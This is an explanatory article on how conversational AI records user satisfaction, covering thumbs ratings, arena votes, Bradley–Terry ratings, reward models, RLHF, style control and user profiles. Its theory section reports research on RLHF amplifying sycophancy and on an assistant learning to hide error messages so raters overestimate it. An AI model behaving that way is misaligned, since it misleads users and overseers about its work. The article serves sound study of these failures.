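# User satisfaction and user profiling in conversational AI: what users' judgements measure and what they miss

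## What user satisfaction and user profiles are, and how they are recorded

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that build them want to know whether the answers are good, but most conversations have no answer key. They therefore record user satisfaction through ratings, votes between rival answers, and signs of approval in what users write next. Many of these systems also keep a user profile, a set of information about one person that can shape the answers that person gets. Satisfaction data are used in public rankings, product decisions and the training of new models, so it matters how often satisfied users also got something useful.

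### One conversation, four measures

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks an assistant for the average yearly growth rate of sales that doubled in five years. The assistant divides 100 per cent by five and wrongly answers 20 per cent, laying out the arithmetic in neat steps. Because growth compounds, 20 per cent a year would multiply sales by about 2.5 over five years, and doubling takes only about 14.9 per cent a year. The owner thanks the assistant, asks for a paragraph to paste into a loan application, and comes back the next day for help with the rest of the form.

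User satisfaction is a user's reported judgement that an answer or conversation met their needs. The owner's satisfaction is high. User benefit is what the answer did for the user, measured by something other than their own approval, such as accuracy, time saved or later wellbeing. The owner is worse off on accuracy than before asking. Engagement is how often, how long or how much people use a system, whether or not they are satisfied or better off. The owner's return visit raises it. Preference is the choice a person makes between two answers. The owner saw only one, so has not expressed a preference. If the owner had also seen a terse reply with the correct 14.9 per cent and a formula, they might have chosen either that or the friendly wrong answer, and the choice would not have shown whether either was good enough.

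In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant at Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) note that a user may be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Engagement is also a misleading measure of satisfaction. Conversations in which developers sounded annoyed lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones, because people with a problem keep typing.

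Researchers do not always keep these measures apart. *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2023) cites a definition of satisfaction as the fulfilment of a user's desire or goal, which makes benefit part of satisfaction. It also counts outside assessors as "users". Outside assessors can also be satisfied with conversations that failed. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 transcripts of AI agents working on tasks such as airline service. Of the conversations they scored as satisfied (at least 5 out of 7), 57.5 per cent had failed the task, almost the same as the 57.3 per cent failure rate for the whole sample. The customers in those transcripts were simulated by language models, so the result is better evidence of how a failed conversation looks to a reader than of how a real customer feels about one.

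### Five ways of recording satisfaction

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is behaviour that someone else interprets as a sign of satisfaction. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class ratings and corrections as explicit, and clicks, skips and time spent as implicit. Five kinds of record are common.

| Record | Who produces it | When | What is missing if the user stays silent |
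|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-session rating | The user, or a hired rater | After the conversation | The view of everyone who left early or skipped the question |
| Thumbs up or down | The user | After any single answer | A verdict on nearly every answer, above all the merely adequate ones |
| Preference vote | A person who sees two answers side by side | After reading both | The whole comparison |
| Implicit feedback | The user, without intending to rate anything | In the next message, or on leaving | Any reaction to the last answer |
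| Estimate from text | A model that classifies the user's words | Afterwards, from the log | Any feeling that the user did not put into words |

End-of-session ratings are the oldest of these. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes collecting them from laboratory participants who complete set tasks and then fill in a questionnaire, from members of the public who have used a live service, such as a bus-timetable phone line in Pittsburgh, and from paid crowdworkers. A user who closes the window may have got what they came for or may have given up, so some systems ask whether they have resolved the request, as Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021) note in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*.

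What a satisfaction rating measures also depends on whether it covers a single response or a whole dialogue. Siro and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 600 single responses and 200 whole dialogues about film recommendations. For single responses, satisfaction correlated most strongly with relevance (0.61). For whole dialogues, it correlated most strongly with whether the system had aroused interest in a new film (0.62) and completed the task (0.60). A product team therefore can't assume that the average of its per-answer scores is the score for the conversation.

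Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are now the most common form of explicit feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found feedback tools in 32 of them, most often a pair of thumbs. Thumbs are ambiguous, though. Some of the 13 eBay users in their tests thought the thumbs referred to the text just generated, while others thought they referred to the feature as a whole. Users also rarely click them. Nam and colleagues counted thumbs on about 0.6 per cent of turns.

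Sparse ratings are a problem mainly because the people who rate are not a random sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis that uses thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that users may rate mostly the notably helpful and the notably bad interactions. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user, 1 per cent of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 10 per cent of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The product records 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29 per cent, although 80 per cent of users were satisfied. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether a rating exists depends on what the rating would have been.

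Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to correct this bias by sorting conversations into topics, estimating quality within each topic, and weighting each estimate by the topic's share of all traffic. The basic method works only if, within each topic, users' decision to rate an answer doesn't depend on its quality. They tested several versions on simulated feedback, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best version was off by 4 to 13, but it needed prior information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. The versions without that information were still off by 22 to 33 points.

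Implicit feedback is far more common than explicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort it into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something the answer left out. In the conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and hardly any of it was praise. In one of their two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying.

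A satisfaction estimator is a model that uses the text of a conversation to predict how satisfied the user was. Nam and colleagues ran a general sentiment classifier over developers' messages and got a positive or negative signal on about 8 per cent of turns, more than 13 times the share that received a thumbs rating. But a third of the conversations had no second message from the user to classify. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports feedback signals in about 12.8 per cent of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection and one of the two that Liu and colleagues used. The gap between this figure and Liu and colleagues' "more than half" is at least partly due to different definitions. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased or extended request as a complaint, while the *WildFeedback* method looks for expressions of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. GPT-4 drew up the criteria for that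 method from conversations with thumbs ratings, so an estimator built this way reflects any ways in which people who give those ratings differ from other users.

### PARADISE: satisfaction as the target

The practice of scoring a dialogue system by how well it pleases its users is older than the chatbots. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a general method for evaluating spoken systems such as telephone timetable services. It rests on one formula:

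$$\text{Performance} = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The symbol κ (kappa) stands for task success. Evaluators list the facts that the caller and system have to exchange, such as the departure city, arrival city and train time, and compare the values exchanged in the dialogue with the correct ones. Then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of values that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. The function N puts κ and the costs on a common scale by subtracting the average of each and dividing by its standard deviation. The weight on success is α, and the weight on each cost is wᵢ.

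Walker and colleagues derive the weights from a survey in which callers rate their satisfaction. A linear regression finds the weights with which task success (κ) and the dialogue costs best predict the survey scores. Evaluators can then score new dialogues without surveying callers.

Their worked example, on made-up data for 16 callers and two train-timetable systems, gives a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repairs. System A has the higher average κ, 0.83 against 0.66, but System B has far fewer repairs and scores higher overall, 0.44 to −0.44 (only a trend, with so few callers). The example is not evidence about real callers, but it shows that the method counts task success only as far as it predicts satisfaction. If callers could not tell a wrong departure time from a right one, α, the weight on task success, would shrink towards zero, and a system that misinformed people smoothly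 would score as well as an accurate one. Walker and colleagues measured success separately, so anyone who looks at κ on its own can see the problem, but most thumbs ratings and votes come without such a measure.

### From votes to ratings

The same target reappears in Chatbot Arena, a public website, now called Arena, where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". What the site collects is preference, and it takes a statistical model to turn millions of separate choices into a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each competitor one rating R and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two ratings:

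$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A stands 400 points above B, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent (odds of 10 to 1). Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and a 100-point lead gives about 64 per cent.

The scale comes from Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch from running Elo updates to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together, so their order makes no difference. Arena's *FAQ* gives another reason for the choice: the model extends easily to other features of an answer, as in style control, which adds length and formatting to the formula. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. A rating therefore shows how voters judged a model relative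 to its rivals, and if every model gave the bakery owner 20 per cent, the leaderboard could look the same as if none did.

### From votes to training: reward models and RLHF

Votes can also change the models themselves. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it takes three steps.

First, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Frik and colleagues point out that a vote alone doesn't show which aspect of the answer decided it.

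Second, developers train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score r meant to predict human preference. The training objective is usually Bradley–Terry again, with scores for answers in place of ratings for competitors:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A gap of about 2.3 in the score, r, corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer, the same odds as a 400-point gap in arena ratings.

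Third, the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for changing the language model too much. People don't vote on these new answers, so the scores depend on what the reward model learned from earlier votes. If voters reliably caught the 20 per cent mistake, answers with similar mistakes would tend to score lower, but if they mostly liked tidy steps and a confident tone, answers with those qualities would score higher.

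This procedure may encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. People who enjoy agreement may vote for it, and training on their votes can make a model more likely to agree. The wrong answer the bakery owner received was a mistake rather than sycophancy. The assistant would have been sycophantic if it had first answered 14.9 per cent, then agreed when the owner objected that it must be 20.

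### User profiles

A user profile is the information that a system holds or infers about one user and can use to shape its answers. The user states some of it, for instance by writing "I run a bakery, keep it short" in a settings box. The system stores some of it from past conversations, through a feature usually called memory, which saves facts or summaries for later use. It might save, for example, that the bakery owner asked about loan terms last month. The system infers the rest. From the way the owner asked about growth rates, it might infer that they have little training in finance, though they never mentioned it.

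Stated facts can go out of date and stored ones can lose their context, but inferred ones may never have been true. Even a true fact may be irrelevant to the request. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators reviewed 3,973 pairs of a prompt and an attribute extracted from the user's earlier conversations. They judged the attribute relevant to the prompt in about 20 per cent of pairs. LLM judges, which are language models that score in place of a person, judged it relevant in between 40 and 60 per cent. A system that relies on its own relevance judgements may well bring up personal details more often than users would like.

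Profiles can also be used in evaluation. An average thumbs rating or an arena rating describes users in general, whereas an evaluator with access to a user's profile can try to predict what that user would approve of. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, built such an evaluator and tested it on 6,474 assistant turns that 90 Chinese users had scored from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. For each user, a language model compares answers that the user scored 3, 4 and 5 on other kinds of task and notes what seems to raise an answer from one score to the next. A judge model uses these notes to score a new answer, and a final step adjusts the predicted scores to the user's scoring habits, because some users score more generously than others.

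The predictions correlated with the users' real scores at 0.36. Generic LLM judges, which had no information about the user, reached 0.21 at best, so the profile helped, although 0.36 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. A much simpler baseline, which used a score from the user's own rating history as the prediction, reached 0.33. Much of the profile's benefit may therefore have come from information about how generously a person scores, and less from information about what that person needs from an answer.

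## Theory: why approval and benefit can separate

The bakery owner thanked the assistant for a wrong answer. If users made such mistakes at random, approving some bad answers and rejecting some good ones, the errors would largely cancel out over millions of ratings. Theorists have described several reasons why they might not: raters may lean slightly towards agreement, see only part of what the system did, act on impulse, or misjudge how an answer turned out. Each argument relies on a simplified model of how people choose, and holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

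### How training amplifies a slight preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic than it was before. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y before RLHF, and r(y) for the reward model's score. RLHF looks for new probabilities π that maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. The exact solution is

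$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Every answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number β is the price of change, so a smaller β means that training pushes harder towards high scores. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number, so in their formulas a larger β means harder training.)

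Suppose raters compare an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief with one that corrects it, and choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Suppose also that the model agreed in half of such cases before training. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), about 7.4, and the model now agrees in about 88 per cent of cases. A larger β weakens the effect:

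| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 53% |

At β = 1, the model agrees exactly as often as raters preferred agreement, and at lower values of β it agrees more often than that.

Theorem 1 covers any trait of an answer. Let g(y) be 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

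$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The left side is the change in how often the model agrees. It is positive exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the answers the model gave before training. In the example, the covariance is about 1.6 and the denominator is about 4.2, which gives the rise of 38 percentage points.

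Theorem 2 gives a simpler test for light training. If Cov(g, r) under π₀, averaged over prompts, is positive, then agreement rises for every β above some threshold. On a single prompt, the covariance is positive when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference (agreeing minus correcting) the reward tilt.

The average score can mislead when training pushes hard, because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the remaining one scores 10. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections average 0.1. When training pushes gently, at β = 10, agreement rises from 50 to 52 per cent. When it pushes harder, at β = 1, agreement falls to about 1 per cent because the rare correction that scores 10 outweighs all the other answers.

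A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive tilt either. If nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is crude flattery that wins only 1 per cent of the time, agreement still wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. But its average score is slightly lower than that of corrections, because the flattering answer's near-certain loss implies a very low score, which pulls the average down. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed in only 1 per cent of cases, the same gap of 0.2 and β of 0.1 would raise that to 7 per cent.

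Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three publicly available reward models then scored them. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Part of this preference may be for an encouraging style, because the instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

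They also had another model write several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative one. They used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to choose the answers, so some match was expected. But the result does show that a tilt measured on staged answers carries over to ordinary ones.

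The proofs assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. They also don't explain why raters would prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief may favour the answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this conjecture, but it would apply to both thumbs ratings and arena votes. It would also fit OpenAI's explanation that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic because the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

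### When raters see only part of the work

Even raters who don't favour answers that agree with them can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything the system did. For example, someone rating a ChatGPT answer drawn from web pages may not have seen those pages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see a partial record of what each system did, form a belief about what probably happened, and tend to prefer the record with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats their choices as if they had seen everything, so it favours whatever looks best to the rater, even when something else is better.

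Their main example is an assistant that installs graphics drivers and then decides whether to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also switch off error messages, in which case a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose the user counts a hidden failure as 1 point worse than an open one. The table applies the researchers' formulas to two users. For the trusting user, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user puts the chance of a hidden failure at only 10 per cent. For the suspicious user, CUDA installs successfully one time in five, and the user puts that chance at 90 per cent.

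| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | Trusting user: true value | Trusting user: apparent value | Suspicious user: true value | Suspicious user: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 5.7 | −1.8 | −1.3 |

With the trusting user, training favours hiding errors because doing so appears to score 5.7 points, although its true score is 3. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the assistant makes raters overestimate it more than they would under the best available behaviour, and so looks better to them. Moderate suspicion would not prevent this. An open failure scores −4 and a silent log scores 1 minus 6 times the user's suspicion, so training favours hiding errors until suspicion exceeds about 83 per cent.

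With the suspicious user, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the log would then show nothing further, which this user would take for a cover-up, so training favours openly attempting the next step even though it will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the assistant gives up real value to keep raters from underestimating it.

Lang and colleagues prove a result for models in which the same events always produce the same record. If the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the former must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be. The gap would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaves and how its environment works, but Lang and colleagues regard that as unrealistic.

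Developers could instead try to correct for what raters can't see. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, a version of RLHF that was given the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour three times, and standard RLHF never did. With real people, developers would first have to find out what each rater believed. Even then, the ratings may lack some of the necessary information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so even unlimited comparisons can't show how differently the user values the two cases. The theory concerns idealised training, but Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence of similar deception in language models.

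### Impulse and reflection

Engagement data raise a different problem, because people with full information can still make choices they later regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. The host means well in either case, so the problem can arise even when a company doesn't put profit ahead of its users.

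In their model, a user looks at a series of items such as posts or videos. The user's reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it still wants to be there, and each item takes time worth W. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p, the item also grips an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide. On these assumptions, an average session contains 1/(1 − q) wanted items and p/(1 − p) unwanted ones, and its net value is

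$$\frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{W p}{1 - p}$$

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the average session has five wanted items and one unwanted item, and is worth 4 to the user. If the platform finds content that keeps the reflective self interested for longer, raising q to 0.875, the average session grows to nine items, eight of them wanted, and its value rises to 7. If the platform instead finds more gripping content, raising p to 0.8, the average session also grows to nine items, but four are unwanted and its value falls to 1. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product, would show the same 50 per cent rise in session length for either change.

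Session length therefore can't show what users want on reflection when the platform can lengthen sessions in both ways. Whether users visit at all is more informative in this model, because the reflective self makes that decision. If p rose to 0.85, a visit would have negative value, and the user would stop coming. A company that tracked only session length would see that figure improve steadily until its most engaged users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help platforms tell the two situations apart.

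The model is less convincing if habit also decides whether people visit, since regular use would then be weak evidence of what they want. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, a judgement about welfare that can't be tested with data. And it describes feeds, where the next item is already there. A chatbot user usually has to write something to continue, which leaves more time to reconsider.

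### What observation cannot separate

A company might hope that a long enough record of a user's choices would eventually expose any bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that in some cases it never will. Their model can describe a user who chooses repeatedly among several assistants, each of which gives right answers at some fixed rate, and who learns from experience which to prefer. A biased user counts a right answer as right with probability u, and a wrong answer as right with probability v (a different quantity from the value v above). An assistant whose true success rate is μ then appears to have the rate

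$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

With u = 1 and v = 0.5, the user notices only half of the wrong answers, so an assistant that is right 40 per cent of the time seems right 70 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues show that this user is as likely to make any given sequence of choices as an unbiased user whose assistant really is right 70 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees just the choices can only guess which user is which. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, several classifiers stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, while an observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the two users apart.

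The proof requires both users to start with the same beliefs and follow the same learning rule, Thompson sampling. Under this rule, a user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate. Real people also act on habit and changing goals.

Biechy and colleagues get a more hopeful result for confirmation bias. In their model, the more a user trusts an option, the more likely they are to overlook its failures, so they can settle permanently on a bad choice. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 rounds by choosing worse options. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone, but they can test for it by making the favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased user keeps choosing it. If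 the user trusts the option enough at the start, a finite run of failures lets the observer identify the bias from the next choice, at any error rate they set. In one simulated setting, guaranteeing that error rate took 260 failures, though 16 were enough to separate the two groups' choices almost completely.

This test doesn't overturn the impossibility result, because it relies on the user overlooking failures more as trust grows. If a user has a fixed bias that makes them miss some successes but never mistake a failure for a success, forcing failures provides no information about the bias. Biechy and colleagues have not tried the test on people and acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive many users away. They also say researchers should never fabricate outcomes, and should work with consenting users in low-stakes settings, using counter-evidence the users can verify.

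### When approval is good evidence

Under certain conditions, the same theories support the objection that people usually know when something has helped them. Lang and colleagues restate a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about raters who see everything relevant and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with true value in place of the score. With enough comparisons, these raters' choices reveal the value of every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. The theorem allows raters to choose the worse answer often, as long as they do so less often when the difference in value is larger.

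Amplification can also benefit the user. If raters preferred the correct answer 55 per cent of the time, the training that raised agreement from 50 to 88 per cent would raise accuracy by the same amount. In most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the user held or hinted at a false belief and the reward models still gave corrections a higher average score. Similarly, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a longer session means a happier user if the impulsive self never takes over.

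Approval is therefore most trustworthy when users rate a result after checking it. A baker who asks why a loaf collapsed can try the advice the next morning, and a rating given then is better evidence than one given on reading the answer. For the wording of a birthday card, the user's satisfaction is most of the benefit. The growth rate on a loan application is harder to judge, because the owner may never learn that it was wrong.

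Even users who miss many errors can rank assistants correctly if they miss the same share of errors from each. If they miss half, as in the example above, assistants that are right 40 and 60 per cent of the time seem to be right 70 and 80 per cent of the time, so the better one still ranks higher. But the ranking can reverse if the better assistant makes obvious mistakes, of which users miss one in ten, and the worse one makes plausible mistakes, of which they miss six in ten. The better assistant then seems to be right 64 per cent of the time and the worse one 76 per cent, so users will prefer the worse one even though it misleads them more often.

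## Evidence from blind votes between anonymous models

The better assistant can lose a vote if its mistakes are easier to spot. Arenas such as Chatbot Arena are a good place to look for such effects because their organisers publish logs of hundreds of thousands of votes. Researchers can compare those votes with the length and formatting of the answers, the date, and the same models' results on tests with known solutions.

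### From prompt to leaderboard

Chatbot Arena picks two models for each visitor, who can send both of them follow-up messages before voting. The visitor can pick a winner, call a tie, or reject both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway the choice.

The organisers then turn the votes into Bradley–Terry ratings. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows Arena's method for a smaller arena. It counts both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, so two useless answers affect the ratings in the same way as two equally excellent ones.

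### Style control

In 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini ranked far higher on Chatbot Arena than many people expected, and Anthropic's Claude ranked lower. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes a look through battles between the two. GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by Li and colleagues, introduced style control to separate the first kind of difference from the rest. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

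$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right)}}$$

β is a model's strength, which the organisers convert to the Elo scale by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of bold phrases, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is the weight of that feature. The organisers fit the strengths and weights together, choosing the values that best predict the votes.

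Suppose model X usually beats model Y and also uses more bold text. If models in general win just as often when they use less bold than usual as when they use more, the weight on bold will be close to zero and X will keep its rating. If they win more often when they use more, the weight will be positive, and the formula will attribute some of X's wins to bold text and lower its rating. The adjusted ranking estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style.

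LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to include the number of emoji in an answer and the answer's emotional tone, from very negative to very positive. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go together with better answers, in which case adjusting for tone would also remove some of the effect of quality.

### What goes with winning in a French arena

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied style control to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They left out ties and measured only the text on the screen when the person voted. Their joint model covers formatting, length and language in 127,092 of these votes, across 116 models. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

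| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

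Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving 50-word window, which barely depends on an answer's total length. High variety may reflect a richer style, but technical terms also raise it.

An 11 per cent rise in the odds is a small advantage in any one battle. Between two evenly matched models, it raises one model's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 52.6 per cent (1.11/2.11), equivalent to an extra 18 rating points. For vocabulary variety, the same calculation gives 53.9 per cent and 27 points.

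The estimates shrink across the table because long answers also tend to have more headers, lists and bold text, so the estimate for a feature fitted alone includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. When Zilinskas and colleagues left the models' identities out of the joint model, the figure for bold rose from 11 to 29.1 per cent, because models that use a lot of bold also tend to win for other reasons.

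Small advantages can still change a leaderboard, because a model that formats heavily gets them in many battles. With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

In July 2026, switching on style control on Compar:IA's live leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. This change does not show that style control removed a bias and revealed the better models, because the new ranking looks more accurate only to someone who already believes that GPT-5.3 is the better model.

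Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use human votes. On all seven, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with the test than the raw ranking did. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation for 38 models was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after the formatting adjustment and 0.635 after the full adjustment. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the 38 models did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that style control brings a ranking closer to ability.

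Style may therefore be a bias, part of what makes an answer good, or both. A clear heading can help someone find the sentence they need, and a longer answer may cover more of the question. Voters also seem to like code blocks where they are useful. In requests for code, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of code blocks went with 13.1 per cent higher odds of winning, while in writing tasks it went with 6.1 per cent lower odds. However, the researchers sorted the tasks with a rough keyword method that they had not validated.

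In the joint model, bold was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3.1 per cent when they voted after several. The figure for vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2 to 13.7 per cent. Perhaps formatting matters less once a person has seen how each model handles follow-up questions. But people choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different tasks or may read more carefully. Zilinskas and colleagues propose showing voters the same content with and without formatting. Until someone runs that experiment, they recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

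### What happens when developers see the votes

*RSI Arena* shows what AI developers may do with such votes, in a case where the developers were themselves AI models. Ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each worked as an agent to train an assistant from the same base model. Visitors at an AI conference and online then chose between the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The arena also included NVIDIA Instruct, which Nvidia had trained from the same base model.

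The longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes in which people picked a winner and the lengths differed. It won 57 per cent of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 per cent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Without style control, NVIDIA Instruct scored 1,182 points and the assistant that Astra had trained scored 1,161. With style control, they scored 1,094 and 1,095. Whether an AI agent had matched Nvidia's engineers therefore depended on how much of the appeal of longer, more formatted answers should count as quality.

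The weights on individual features were unstable. Huang and colleagues estimated them separately for two rounds of votes, using Arena's formula, and compared them with those that Arena published in 2024:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
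| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Some of this variation is noise, because each RSI Arena round had only about a thousand usable votes. Some of it probably comes from the overlap between features that Zilinskas and colleagues found. (The French weights use a different scale. Arena divides each difference by the two answers' total, so that two bold phrases against one counts the same as twenty against ten.)

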